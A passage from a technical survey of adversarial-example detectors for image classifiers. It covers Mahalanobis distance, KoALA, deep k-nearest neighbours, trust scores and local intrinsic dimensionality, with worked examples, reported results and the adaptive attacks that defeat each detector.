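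The detector's success against unaware attackers also depends on the network. On a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the detector caught 1% of images at the smallest perturbation and 50% at the largest.

Borji's experiment shows that the Mahalanobis distance gives an attacker a usable gradient, and that the attacker can bring the distance back to normal without changing the network's answer. It doesn't show that an adaptive attacker can evade the detector as easily with an ordinary adversarial example, because Borji ran the adaptive attack only on heavily altered images. An attacker who can change the image as much as they like has far more freedom than one limited to changes of 8/255, and keeping the right label is easier than forcing a wrong one.

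### Two distances to the class centres

Adding a second distance that reacts to different changes might make the attack harder if an attacker can bring the first back to normal. Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, replace the network's last layer with two classifiers, each of which picks the class whose centre is nearest to the image's representation. The classifiers measure distance differently, and the detector flags the image when they pick different classes.

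The method first rescales every representation $p$ and class centre $c$ to positive numbers that sum to one. The first distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows when many coordinates shift a little:

$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p) = \sum_i c_i \log\frac{c_i}{p_i}$$

The second, which Li and Shoukry call an L0 distance, counts the coordinates whose difference $|c_i - p_i|$ is more than $\tau$ times the average difference. Their main tests use $\tau = 0.75$.

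Suppose an image has the representation (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), class A has its centre at (0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20), and class B has its centre at (0.45, 0.05, 0.25, 0.25). The divergence is 0.020 from A and 0.184 from B, so the first classifier answers A. All four coordinates differ from A's by the same amount, which gives a count of 4, and only two differ from B's, which gives a count of 2, so the second classifier answers B. The detector flags the image because the two classifiers disagree.

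The idea is that an attacker who can make only a limited total change must either change many coordinates slightly or a few coordinates a lot, and each kind of change should disrupt only one of the two classifiers. Li and Shoukry prove that if the centres of the right and wrong classes differ enough in some coordinate, no permitted change can make both classifiers choose the wrong class. The proof assumes that the attack moves the representation by a limited distance and changes no coordinate by more than 3/16 of its original value. They call the second condition mild, but an attacker only has to respect a limit on the *pixels*, and a small change to the pixels can alter a representation a great deal.

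The two classifiers also have to agree on clean images, which they don't do by default. Li and Shoukry therefore fine-tune the network on clean images to bring each image close to its class centre by both measures. Before this step, the detector with a ResNet-18 accepted and correctly classified only 5.26% of clean images.

The tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The attacks were PGD, FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, at L-infinity budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Under PGD at 2/255, 3,345 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images met the theorem's conditions, and the detector made no errors on them. With CLIP, only 510 of 5,000 images met the conditions.

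On all the CIFAR-10 images, the abstract reports a precision of 0.96 (the share of alarms that were justified) and a recall of 0.97 (the share of attacked images that were either flagged or still classified correctly). These figures are for KoALA+, an extended version that adds coordinates that encode the class and a third distance. The plain version had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.81. A separate test used only images that had passed as clean before the attack, and counted an attack as caught only if the detector flagged the image. In that test, the plain version caught 64% to 66% of attacks and KoALA+ caught 69% to 74%.

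With CLIP, the plain version flagged or misclassified 44% of clean images. A three-distance variant raised recall with CLIP from 0.85 to 0.94, but Li and Shoukry attribute the gain to attacks that made the outputs of all three classifiers nearly random, so they seldom agreed. These rates are for standard attacks. An adaptive attacker would look for an image that both distances place nearest to the same wrong class, and the theorem rules this out only for changes that satisfy its conditions.

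## Agreement among nearest neighbours: the deep k-nearest neighbours method

KoALA and the Mahalanobis detector reduce each class to its centre. A detector can instead keep every training image and look up the ones most like the input. If a network labels an image "3", most of the training images with similar representations should be 3s too. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, built a classifier that makes this check at every layer of the network.

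The method uses every layer because the labels of an adversarial example's neighbours should change from layer to layer. Suppose an attacker alters an 8 so that the network reads it as a 3. The pixels still resemble other 8s, but the output puts the image among the 3s, so some layer in between must have moved it from one class towards the other. A genuine 3 should have mostly 3s around it at every layer.

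### From neighbour labels to credibility

The method, often shortened to DkNN, works on a network that someone has already trained in the usual way.

1. Run every training image through the network and store its representation at each layer, together with its label.
2. For a new input $x$, find the $k$ stored representations closest to its own at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel measure closeness by the angle between vectors, and they speed up the search with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar vectors into the same bucket.
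3. For each candidate label $j$, count the neighbours with any other label, over all layers. This disagreement count is $\alpha(x,j)$.
4. Compare the count with the counts for a calibration set $A$. These are labelled images that played no part in training, each scored with its true label.

The comparison gives every label an empirical p-value, the share of calibration counts that are at least as high:

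$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda} \big|\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}\big|, \qquad p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

Here $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of $k$ neighbour labels at layer $\lambda$. The method predicts the label with the largest p-value, so its prediction can differ from the network's. This p-value is the *credibility* of the prediction. The *confidence* is one minus the second-largest p-value.

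Take a network with four layers and $k = 75$, which makes 300 neighbours in all. An altered 8 might produce these labels:

| Layer | Labelled 3 | Labelled 8 | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| 3 | 70 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 205 | 85 | 10 |

The disagreement count for "3" is 300 − 205 = 95. If 15 of 750 calibration images have a count of 95 or more, the p-value is 15/750 = 0.02. The count for "8" is 215, and if no calibration image has a count that high, its p-value is 0. The method therefore predicts "3" with a confidence of 1 and a credibility of 0.02. Confidence is high because the other labels fit even worse, and credibility is low because "3" fits this image worse than the true labels fit nearly all ordinary images. Papernot and McDaniel found that confidence was high on most inputs, so the method relies on credibility to detect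 adversarial examples.

### What the calibration step guarantees

The comparison with held-out data comes from conformal prediction, a general method for turning a score into a p-value with a known error rate. If $x$ comes from the same distribution as the 750 calibration images, the disagreement count for its true label is equally likely to have any rank among the 751 counts. The chance that 15 or fewer calibration counts are at least as large is therefore at most 16/751, or about 2.1%. Credibility is never lower than the p-value of the true label, so rejecting every image with a credibility of 0.02 or less will reject at most about 2.1% of clean images on average. In general, the threshold is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate.

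This is useful, since most detectors need a separate experiment to find their false positive rate. But the guarantee only limits false alarms, not how often a wrong label gets a high p-value, even on natural images. A method that replaced the disagreement counts with random numbers would satisfy the same guarantee, but it couldn't tell right labels from wrong ones.

Even the limit on false alarms no longer holds under attack. It relies on the input being a random draw from the distribution that produced the calibration images. An attacker chooses the input, perhaps using the calibration counts, so its rank among them is no longer a matter of chance. (Later work on robust conformal prediction tries to recover a guarantee for every input within a perturbation budget.) Whether credibility catches attacks therefore depends on how hard it is to change the neighbours, which only experiments can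 show.

### Results against unaware attackers

Papernot and McDaniel tested small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They used $k = 75$ and set aside 750 test images for calibration on MNIST and SVHN, and 850 on GTSRB. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, going from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

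Credibility was low on images unlike the training data. For the MNIST version, it averaged 6% on pictures of letters and 9% on digits rotated by 45 degrees, compared with 33% and 31% for softmax confidence. Papernot and McDaniel also looked for test images with high credibility for a label other than the official one, and found digits that the makers of MNIST and SVHN had mislabelled. The neighbours can also help people understand a mistake. An ImageNet network gave the label "basketball" to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. The ten nearest training images in that class all showed basketball players, often with the ball in the air near the top of the picture.

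They then made adversarial examples for the underlying network and gave them to both classifiers. The budgets for FGSM and BIM were 0.25 on MNIST, 0.05 on SVHN and 0.1 on traffic signs.

| Images | Attack | Accuracy, network alone | Accuracy, DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
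| SVHN | BIM | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| Traffic signs | BIM | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Traffic signs | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

Papernot and McDaniel obtained the 94.4% by running the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$, which stops just past the decision boundary. An image there still has many neighbours from its original class, so counting neighbours over all layers restores the right label. BIM continues past the boundary, and against it the method recovered only 13.6% to 17.9% of the labels. The method would presumably have recovered fewer than 94.4% of the labels if the Carlini-Wagner attack had used a higher $\kappa$.

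Most of the remaining wrong answers had low credibility. On traffic signs, credibility was below 0.5 for most adversarial examples, whereas softmax confidence in the wrong class was often above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. This is an improvement in ranking, but under the conformal guarantee, a threshold of 0.5 could reject up to half of all clean images. Papernot and McDaniel present the result in diagrams of accuracy against credibility, which don't give a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

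They also describe credibility as well calibrated, but it can't be in the sense that expected calibration error (ECE) measures. Credibility is a p-value that ranks an image among ordinary images, so by design many ordinary images score low. In a later reimplementation on MNIST, clean images had an average credibility of 0.66 and an accuracy of 98.8%. If one reads credibility as the probability of being right, its ECE on those images is at least 0.32.

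### Matching another image's representation

An attacker who knows about the method has to change the neighbours as well as the label. A way to do this already existed. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had stopped aiming at the label altogether. They took a source image $x_s$ and a guide image $x_g$ from another class, and searched for an image close to the source in pixels whose representation at a chosen layer is close to the guide's:

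$$\min_{x} \|\phi(x) - \phi(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x - x_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

They attacked a late layer of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, using 100 random pairs of source and guide images and $\delta = 10$ on the scale of 0 to 255. The network never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's label, although the attack's objective did not include labels. For 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours.

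Sabour and colleagues also found that the altered images were not outliers. Under a Gaussian fitted to the representations around each guide, the altered image was about as likely as nearby natural images. Images from Szegedy and colleagues' attack, which targets the label, fitted such a Gaussian badly. Density and neighbour methods therefore rely on a signal that is a by-product of attacks that ignore the representation, at least at the layer in question. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar attack that can steer an image towards any chosen representation, whether or not that representation belongs to a real image.

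The attack's success depended heavily on the depth of the layer. At $\delta = 10$, it brought the representation to within 12% of the original distance from the guide on the late layer, but only to within 66% on the second convolutional layer. Sabour and colleagues also report that the method often failed on handwritten characters and low-resolution images unless they allowed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible.

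In their own adaptive test, Papernot and McDaniel aimed this attack at the first convolutional layer. For each test image, they used as the guide the input from another class whose representation at that layer was closest to the test image's. They reasoned that an image that matches the guide at this layer will also resemble it at all later layers. The attack changed the method's answer for 19.6% of MNIST images at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and for 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1.

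They responded to the 70% figure by arguing that the successful images no longer looked like the originals. In their samples, the altered digits are either ambiguous or have visibly turned into the wrong digit, in which case the classifier's answer is arguably right. They concluded that an L-infinity budget is a poor definition of a harmless change. The objection is reasonable for digits, where a few strokes separate one class from another. But the visible changes may have come from the choice of attack. Representations in early layers are the hardest to change, and the method was already known to work less well on small digits. Matching a guide image exactly also gains the attacker nothing, because the classifier only counts the neighbours' labels.

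### A gradient attack on the neighbour count

In the worked example, the attack succeeds although only 20 of the 75 neighbours at the first layer are 3s. The method adds up the neighbour counts from all the layers, so a large majority at the later ones is enough. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) designed an attack that exploits this.

The difficulty is that neighbour counts have no useful gradient. A small change to the pixels usually leaves the same 75 neighbours in place, so the count doesn't move, and then it jumps when one neighbour replaces another. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the jump with a smooth step. They chose training images $x_1, \dots, x_m$ from the target class that were close to the input at the first layer, and minimised

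$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{\lambda} \sigma\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i) - f_\lambda(x+\delta)\|_2 - \eta_\lambda\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4t}}$$

within the perturbation budget. Here $f_\lambda$ is the representation at layer $\lambda$, and $\eta_\lambda$ is the average distance from a training image to its $k$-th neighbour. A training image at a distance of $\eta_\lambda + 0.5$ contributes 0.88 to the sum, and one at $\eta_\lambda - 0.5$ contributes 0.12. The search therefore works to pull target-class images inside the radius where they would count as neighbours, and it gains little from bringing them any closer. Their attacker has full knowledge, including the training and calibration data.

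They tested it on a reimplementation of the MNIST version. The table compares it with Papernot and McDaniel's first-layer attack. Distortion and credibility are averages over the successful attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy left | L2 distortion | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83% | – | 0.664 |
| First-layer attack, L-infinity 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.081 |
| Gradient attack, L-infinity 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.104 |
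| First-layer attack, L2 | 16.02% | 3.46 | 0.019 |
| Gradient attack, L2 | 0.00% | 2.16 | 0.048 |
| First-layer attack, larger L2 allowance | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.139 |
| Gradient attack, larger L2 allowance | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.376 |

Two adaptive attacks with the same L-infinity budget of 0.2 left accuracies of 88.91% and 17.44%. Most of the robustness in the original test was due to a weak attack. At a budget of 0.3, accuracy fell to zero.

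The new images also weaken the reply that the attacks change what an image means. Some L2 attacks did change a digit's meaning, for example by closing the top of a 4 so that it could pass for a 9. The L-infinity attacks usually spread their changes over the whole image, and people wouldn't see a different digit. For one attacked 6, Sitawarin and Wagner found that the nearest neighbours were still mostly 6s at the first layer but nearly all 5s at the last.

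Credibility held up better than accuracy. About 55% of clean images had a credibility above 0.9, and most attacked images were below 0.1. Rejecting everything below 0.1 cut accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%, a large loss for MNIST. This is about the loss to expect from the conformal guarantee, since a threshold of 0.1 can reject up to about 10% of clean images. The threshold still let through 28% of the attacks at a budget of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3.

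Sitawarin and Wagner nevertheless conclude that credibility is a more robust guide than softmax confidence. A rough comparison supports them, since a softmax threshold accepted nearly all the MNIST images that Hein and colleagues attacked at a budget of 0.3. But the gradient attack was not designed to raise credibility. With the same objective and a larger L2 allowance, average credibility rose to 0.376, and Sitawarin and Wagner expected simple tuning to raise it further.

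### Single-layer classifiers and a stronger attack

The same researchers thought neighbours could still make a good defence. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, dropped the network's last layer and classified images by a vote among the 75 nearest training images at a single convolutional layer. On MNIST, the average L2 change needed to fool the classifier rose from 1.47 for an ordinary network to 2.11. The best result, 3.07, came from the representations of an autoencoder trained without labels, but its accuracy on clean images was only 95.1%.

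One of their networks, adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget, looked almost immune to the gradient attack. They suspected that its gradients were misleading the search, so they tried a slower attack that uses only the predicted labels. On the first 100 test images, this attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of about 2.0, much closer than those the gradient attack found.

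They also proposed a version with a provable limit. If a network can't move a representation by more than $L$ times the change in the pixels, and the nearest training image of the right class is at distance $d_r$ while the nearest of any other class is at $d_w$, then a single-neighbour classifier keeps its answer for every change with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{d_w - d_r}{2L}$$

Unlike KoALA's theorem, this guarantee covers every change to the pixels up to a given size. On MNIST, their version could certify the answers on 80% of test images against L2 changes of up to 0.5, and on 36% against changes of up to 1. The certificate shows that the label stays the same under such changes, but the label may still be wrong.

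The uncertified results depended on the attack, which Sitawarin and Wagner improved a year later in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020). The earlier attack fixed its target images and the radius $\eta$ at the start, and both became outdated as the image changed. The new attack recomputes them regularly during the search, moves the image away from training images of the right class, and starts some runs from real images of a wrong class to avoid getting stuck. The table gives the average L2 change each attack needed on MNIST, with the Carlini-Wagner attack used for the two networks without neighbours.

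| Classifier | Clean accuracy | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.40 (Carlini-Wagner) | – |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.5% | 2.83 (Carlini-Wagner) | – |
| Neighbours in pixel space | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| DkNN | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| DkNN, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single layer | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Single layer, adversarially trained | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 |

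Fooling DkNN still takes a change about 25% larger than fooling the ordinary network, so the neighbours help a little. Adversarial training alone doubles the required change. Adding neighbours to an adversarially trained network improved its accuracy on unaltered images but made it easier to fool. Sitawarin and Wagner also attacked a small version of a defence by Dubey and colleagues, who had searched for neighbours among more than a billion images to protect ImageNet classifiers. On MNIST, fooling the small version took a change of only 1.26, less than for the ordinary network, though this doesn't show that the full-scale system fails.

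Even these figures probably overstate what an attacker needs. When a classifier uses a single nearest neighbour in pixel space, an exact method can compute the smallest change that fools it. On a task with two digits, that change averaged 2.48, while the 2020 attack needed 2.75 and the 2019 attack 3.43. No such method exists for neighbours in a network's representations.

The same paper provides the best evidence in favour of credibility. Attacks that look for the smallest change leave credibility very low, so Sitawarin and Wagner kept only images whose neighbours nearly all belonged to the wrong class. When about 98% of the neighbours had the wrong label, credibility was at least 0.275 and the average change rose from 1.75 to 3.39. For a credibility of 1, the average was 4.03. These changes were clearly visible to people and contained recognisable parts of the target digit. Sitawarin and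 Wagner took this as a sign that credibility might filter out L2 attacks on MNIST, but added that a better attack could prove them wrong.

Two other results give some reason for that caution. Their L-infinity attack of 2019 had an average L2 length of 3.48, about the same as here, at a budget of 0.2, but it spread the change so thinly that the digits still looked like the same digits. More than a quarter of those images passed the threshold of 0.1. Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density had also needed large changes on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10.

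### Other ways to score the neighbours

Credibility summarises hundreds of neighbours at several layers, but simpler scores exist. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a *trust score* that needs only two distances:

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

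The distance to a class is the distance to its closest training image, optionally after discarding the images in the sparsest parts of each class. An image at distance 2 from the predicted class and 6 from the nearest alternative scores 3. If the distances are reversed, it scores 1/3, a warning that another class is closer than the predicted one.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous inputs, so the score detects disagreement with that classifier, which is not always an error. In tests on ordinary inputs, the score ranked answers better than the classifier's own confidence did on small tabular datasets. It gave little or no improvement on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10,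 whichever late layer they used, and they call the result on CIFAR-100 essentially negative. They did not test the score on adversarial examples, but an attack like Sabour and colleagues' would probably raise it, because the attack moves the input's representation very close to that of an image from the wrong class.

The ISTI-CNR group in Pisa did test neighbours against attacks, and on ImageNet rather than on digits. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues, in *Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks*, keep the network's answer $c$ and check it against the $k$ nearest training images at one layer:

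$$s(x,c) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, \mathbf{1}\{c_i = c\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the label of the $i$-th neighbour, and the indicator is 1 when that label matches the network's answer. The weights $w_i$ can be equal, or they can favour closer neighbours, for example $w_i = 1/d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour. With equal weights, the formula gives the share of neighbours that agree with the network.

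They used 1,000 neighbours for OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, and attacked it with FGSM and with Szegedy and colleagues' method. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the best version wrongly flagged about 15% of clean images and missed about 15% of attacks. With a much lower threshold, it kept over 98% of correctly classified clean images and caught more than half of the Szegedy attacks and more than 40% of the FGSM ones. Some of the attacks it missed had changed the network's label to a similar class, such as from one breed of Swiss mountain dog to another.

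The choice of layer mattered more on the newer InceptionV3 network. The table gives the accuracy of a distance-weighted score at the equal-error threshold, where 50% is chance. The repeated attack took 20 small gradient-sign steps towards a random class.

| Layer | One-step attack | Repeated attack | Natural mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early block (5b) | 59.5% | 63.0% | 49.1% |
| Middle block (6d) | 71.6% | 85.0% | 69.5% |
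| Last block (7c) | 74.5% | 52.8% | 79.0% |

At the last block, the repeated attack changed the neighbours along with the label, and the score was little better than guessing. The middle block gave the best average over both attacks, 79.2%. Natural mistakes were easiest to catch at the last block, so an operator who tuned the detector on them would choose that block and leave the detector vulnerable to the repeated attack.

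None of the three scores measures how far an image is from the training data. DkNN counts labels and ignores distance. The trust score uses only the ratio of distances, so distances of 2 and 6 give the same score as 200 and 600. Carrara and colleagues' score weights neighbours by distance, but it also stays the same when every distance grows by the same factor. An image far from all the training data can therefore score well if its neighbours happen to agree, even though its density under a class would be low. Detectors based on the neighbour distances themselves are designed to use the information these scores discard.

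Carrara and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker. They expected representations to be more reliable than the final label because attack algorithms aim only at the label. Sabour and colleagues had already shown on CaffeNet that an attack can target representations too. Their attack also worked on the last pooling layer, the same kind of layer that gave Carrara and colleagues their best results on OverFeat.

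## Neighbour distances and graphs: intrinsic dimensionality and related detectors

The simplest score based on neighbour distances is the average distance from an image to its nearest training images. It flags isolated images, but it can't distinguish different arrangements of neighbours with the same average distance. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, illustrate this with a clean point and an adversarial one. Both have 50 neighbours within a fixed radius, an average neighbour distance of 0.19 and a kernel density of 0.92, but their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) differs. It is about 1.5 for the clean point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

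### How fast the number of neighbours grows

LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If data points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of points found. On a flat sheet it multiplies the number by four, and in a solid block by eight. The growth rate therefore reveals the dimension. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$, the definition is

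$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

For points spread evenly over an $m$-dimensional surface, $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$ and the LID is exactly $m$. In practice one estimates it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their mean is −0.59, so the estimate is 1.7. With distances 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the mean is −0.118 and the estimate is 8.5. In the second case, no neighbour is close and several are at nearly the same distance. This is typical of high-dimensional spaces, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface.

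Distances of 30, 35, 38 and 40 also give 8.5, because the formula uses only ratios. Like the trust score, LID doesn't measure how far away the training data are.

### Why adversarial inputs might score higher

Ma and colleagues start from the off-manifold hypothesis. A natural image lies on a manifold of fairly low dimension, and its LID should be close to that dimension. An attack can change every pixel, so it can push the image in any of thousands of directions, most of which lead off the manifold. The altered image's neighbours then probably come from more than one manifold, and together they span more dimensions than any single manifold does.

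Moving a point off a manifold raises its estimated dimensionality. Suppose the point with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 moves 3 units straight off the surface on which they lie. By Pythagoras, the distances become 3.16, 3.61, 4.24 and 5. The estimate rises from 1.7 to 4.2 because the point no longer has any close neighbours.

However, this argument can fail if an attack moves the representation so far that nearly all its neighbours belong to the wrong class. These neighbours then come mostly from one manifold again, and the LID can be as low as for a natural image of that class.

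### The detector and its results

The detector computes one LID estimate for each layer of the network and combines them:

1. Divide clean images into minibatches of 100. Attack each image, and make a third version with random noise of the same size as the attack.
2. At each layer, measure the distance from the representation of every version to those of the clean images in the minibatch, and compute the LID from the nearest 20 (30 for SVHN).
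3. Train a logistic regression on the resulting list of scores, with attacked images as one class and clean and noisy images as the other.

The minibatches save a lot of computation, but they make the estimate crude. A random minibatch of CIFAR-10 images has only about ten trucks, so the 20 nearest neighbours of a clean truck must include images from other classes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on such small samples and rely on the regression to compensate. In the procedure as printed, the minibatch also contains the clean original of each attacked image, which an operator would not normally have. It's unclear how much this affects the results.

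The table gives the detector's AUROCs. Except in the last column, training and testing used the same attack.

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, density and dropout | CIFAR-10, LID trained on one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.969 | 0.976 | 0.824 | 0.704 | 0.824 |
| BIM, stopped at the first wrong answer | 0.996 | 0.876 | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.823 |
| BIM, continued well beyond it | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.916 |
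| JSMA | 0.922 | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.889 | 0.899 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.938 | 0.933 |

LID beat the combination of kernel density and dropout variance in every case and transferred well to attacks it had not been trained on. Dropout variance transferred much less reliably. When trained on the one-step attack, it had an AUROC of 0.027 on the longer BIM attack, which lowers the variance.

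On CIFAR-10, LID scores from the convolutional layers were of little use, and the signal was strongest at the softmax output. This may explain the excellent result on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which by default stops where two classes have nearly equal softmax values. For most clean images, the network gives one class a softmax value near 1. The attacked image is therefore about equally far from the clean images of both classes, and equal distances give a high LID. If this explanation is right, the detector is partly responding to low confidence, and an attacker can avoid low confidence by continuing past the decision boundary.

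### High-confidence attacks and a failed adaptive attack

Ma and colleagues did test an attacker who knew about the detector. They added a penalty for high LID to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_{\mathrm{LID}}(x')\big)$$

The penalty used the LID at the logits, and they chose $\alpha$ by binary search for each of 1,000 images. The attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images against a detector that used only that layer, and on every image against the full detector. They concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective doesn't make detection harder.

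In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain the failure differently. The attack had no distance limit, so any failure means the search got stuck. The gradient of the LID penalty shows how to move relative to the current nearest neighbours, but as the image moves, its nearest neighbours change. The direction that helps with the current neighbours may be useless for finding better ones.

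Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem by ignoring the detector and running an ordinary attack on the classifier, with a high confidence setting and an L-infinity budget of 0.015 (just under 4/255). The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector labelled 97% of the attacked images as clean, compared with 98% of unaltered test images. An attacker unaware of the detector could therefore defeat it just by raising the attack's confidence setting. Ma and colleagues had left variations in attack confidence to future work, and they told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend LID as a defence.

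An obvious remedy is to train the detector on high-confidence examples too. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tried this with the original networks and code in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack at five values of its confidence setting $\kappa$, and trained the detector either on the value it was tested on or on all five. These are the CIFAR-10 results.

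| $\kappa$ | AUROC, same $\kappa$ | Attacks caught, same $\kappa$ | Attacks caught, trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.939 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.832 | 43% | 43% |
| 30 | 0.829 | 43% | 44% |
| 40 | 0.829 | 40% | 42% |

Even a detector trained on exactly the attack it was tested on missed more than half of the examples at $\kappa = 20$ and above. Training on a mixture didn't help with those and halved the detection rate at $\kappa = 0$. One would expect this if low-confidence examples have high LID and high-confidence examples don't, since a logistic regression can't easily flag both groups without also flagging clean images. The detection rates are reported without false positive rates, so the AUROCs are more informative.

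Changing the attack also lowered the detection rate. The elastic-net attack (EAD) extends the Carlini-Wagner attack with a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which favours changing fewer pixels. At $\kappa = 0$ on CIFAR-10, a detector trained on EAD examples caught only 43% of them for one version of the attack and 65% for another.

Lu and colleagues also made adversarial examples on a different network and transferred them to the target network. On MNIST, with EAD at $\kappa = 40$, the detector caught 31%, and the target network labelled fewer than 1% correctly among the rest, so about 68% of the images fooled both. The low detection rates on CIFAR-10 are weaker evidence against the detector. It flagged only 1% of the Carlini-Wagner examples at $\kappa = 0$, but the target network still classified 96% of the examples correctly, so few of them needed to be detected.

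An independent comparison by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, found that the LID detector had a high false positive rate on every dataset except MNIST when its training examples came from some attacks, such as PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The detector did well against HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the predicted labels, on CIFAR-10 but not on the other datasets. The review attributes the failures to the attack ending at the decision boundary, where distances are hard to interpret. That doesn't fit well with the idea that LID mainly detects images near the boundary, so the idea is at best a partial explanation of how LID works.

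### Keeping the distances separate

The LID formula averages $k$ logarithms into one number, and very different arrangements can have the same average. Neighbours at 1.82, 1.82, 1.82 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, just like neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, therefore skip the averaging. Their version, multiLID, passes every term to the detector:

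$$\mathrm{multiLID}(x)_i = -\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k$$

With 20 neighbours at 13 layers, this gives 260 numbers per image instead of 13. They also chose the layers more carefully and replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn non-linear rules.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, multiLID had an AUROC of 1.000 against FGSM, BIM, PGD, AutoAttack, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. On ImageNet, the original LID detector had an AUROC of only 0.603 against DeepFool and 0.620 against Carlini-Wagner. Most of the gain came from keeping the terms separate, since logistic regression on the separate terms reached at least 0.998.

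All these attackers were unaware of the detector, and Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack, with fixed attack settings. They don't claim to have solved the actual problem, and their detectors transferred only between similar attacks. On ImageNet, a multiLID detector trained on FGSM averaged 51.7% accuracy on images from the other five attacks and their clean counterparts, where guessing gives 50%. Transfer from PGD to BIM, which are similar attacks, gave an accuracy of 97.9%.

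Some of these failures would not show up in the AUROC. A detector trained on DeepFool ranked every BIM image on ImageNet as more suspicious than every clean one, for an AUROC of 1.000, but its accuracy was 51.9% because the threshold was in the wrong place. An operator who didn't know which attack to expect would have no way to correct the threshold.

### The same geometry in other models

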